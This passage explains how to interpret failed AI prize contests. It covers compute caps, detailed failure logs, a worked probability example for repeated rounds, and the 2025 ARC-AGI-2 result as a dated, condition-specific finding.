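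The budget matters just as much. An organiser who needs a cap for the prize can still rerun the best few entries with ten times the computing and a stronger model. If the score rises sharply, the cap was partly to blame for the low result. If it barely changes, the low result is stronger evidence that AI systems can't yet do the task, though the 2024 ARC leaderboard shows that a better model may be only weeks away.

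Published logs should let outsiders see whether the system failed each task because it gave a wrong answer, ran out of time, crashed or never started. A low score is much better evidence of a limit on the system's ability if it finished every task with plenty of budget left than if a hundred answers are missing. The best logs also show how close the system came to succeeding, for example that an agent completed nine of a game's ten levels.

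Repeating the contest helps only if something changes. In the earlier example, suppose that each round brings a new 0.5 chance of a capable entrant, but that the computing limit stays the same and has a 0.4 chance of being high enough. If the ability exists, the chance of no winner after n rounds is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5ⁿ

After three rounds, there is a 65% chance that the prize goes unclaimed even if AI systems have the ability, so a reader who started at 50% should still see a 39% chance that they have it. Even after a hundred failed rounds, that estimate would not fall below 37.5%, because more entrants cannot make up for a budget that is too small. If the organiser first raised the budget until it had a 0.9 chance of being enough, three failed rounds would lower the reader's estimate to about 18%.

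AI abilities can change between rounds as new models appear, so a report of a failure should include the date and the conditions of the test. In the 2025 ARC Prize contest, for example, none of 1,455 teams had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by 3 November 2025 with a system that ran offline on about $50 of computing. That result doesn't show that AI can't solve ARC-AGI-2 under other conditions or at a later date.
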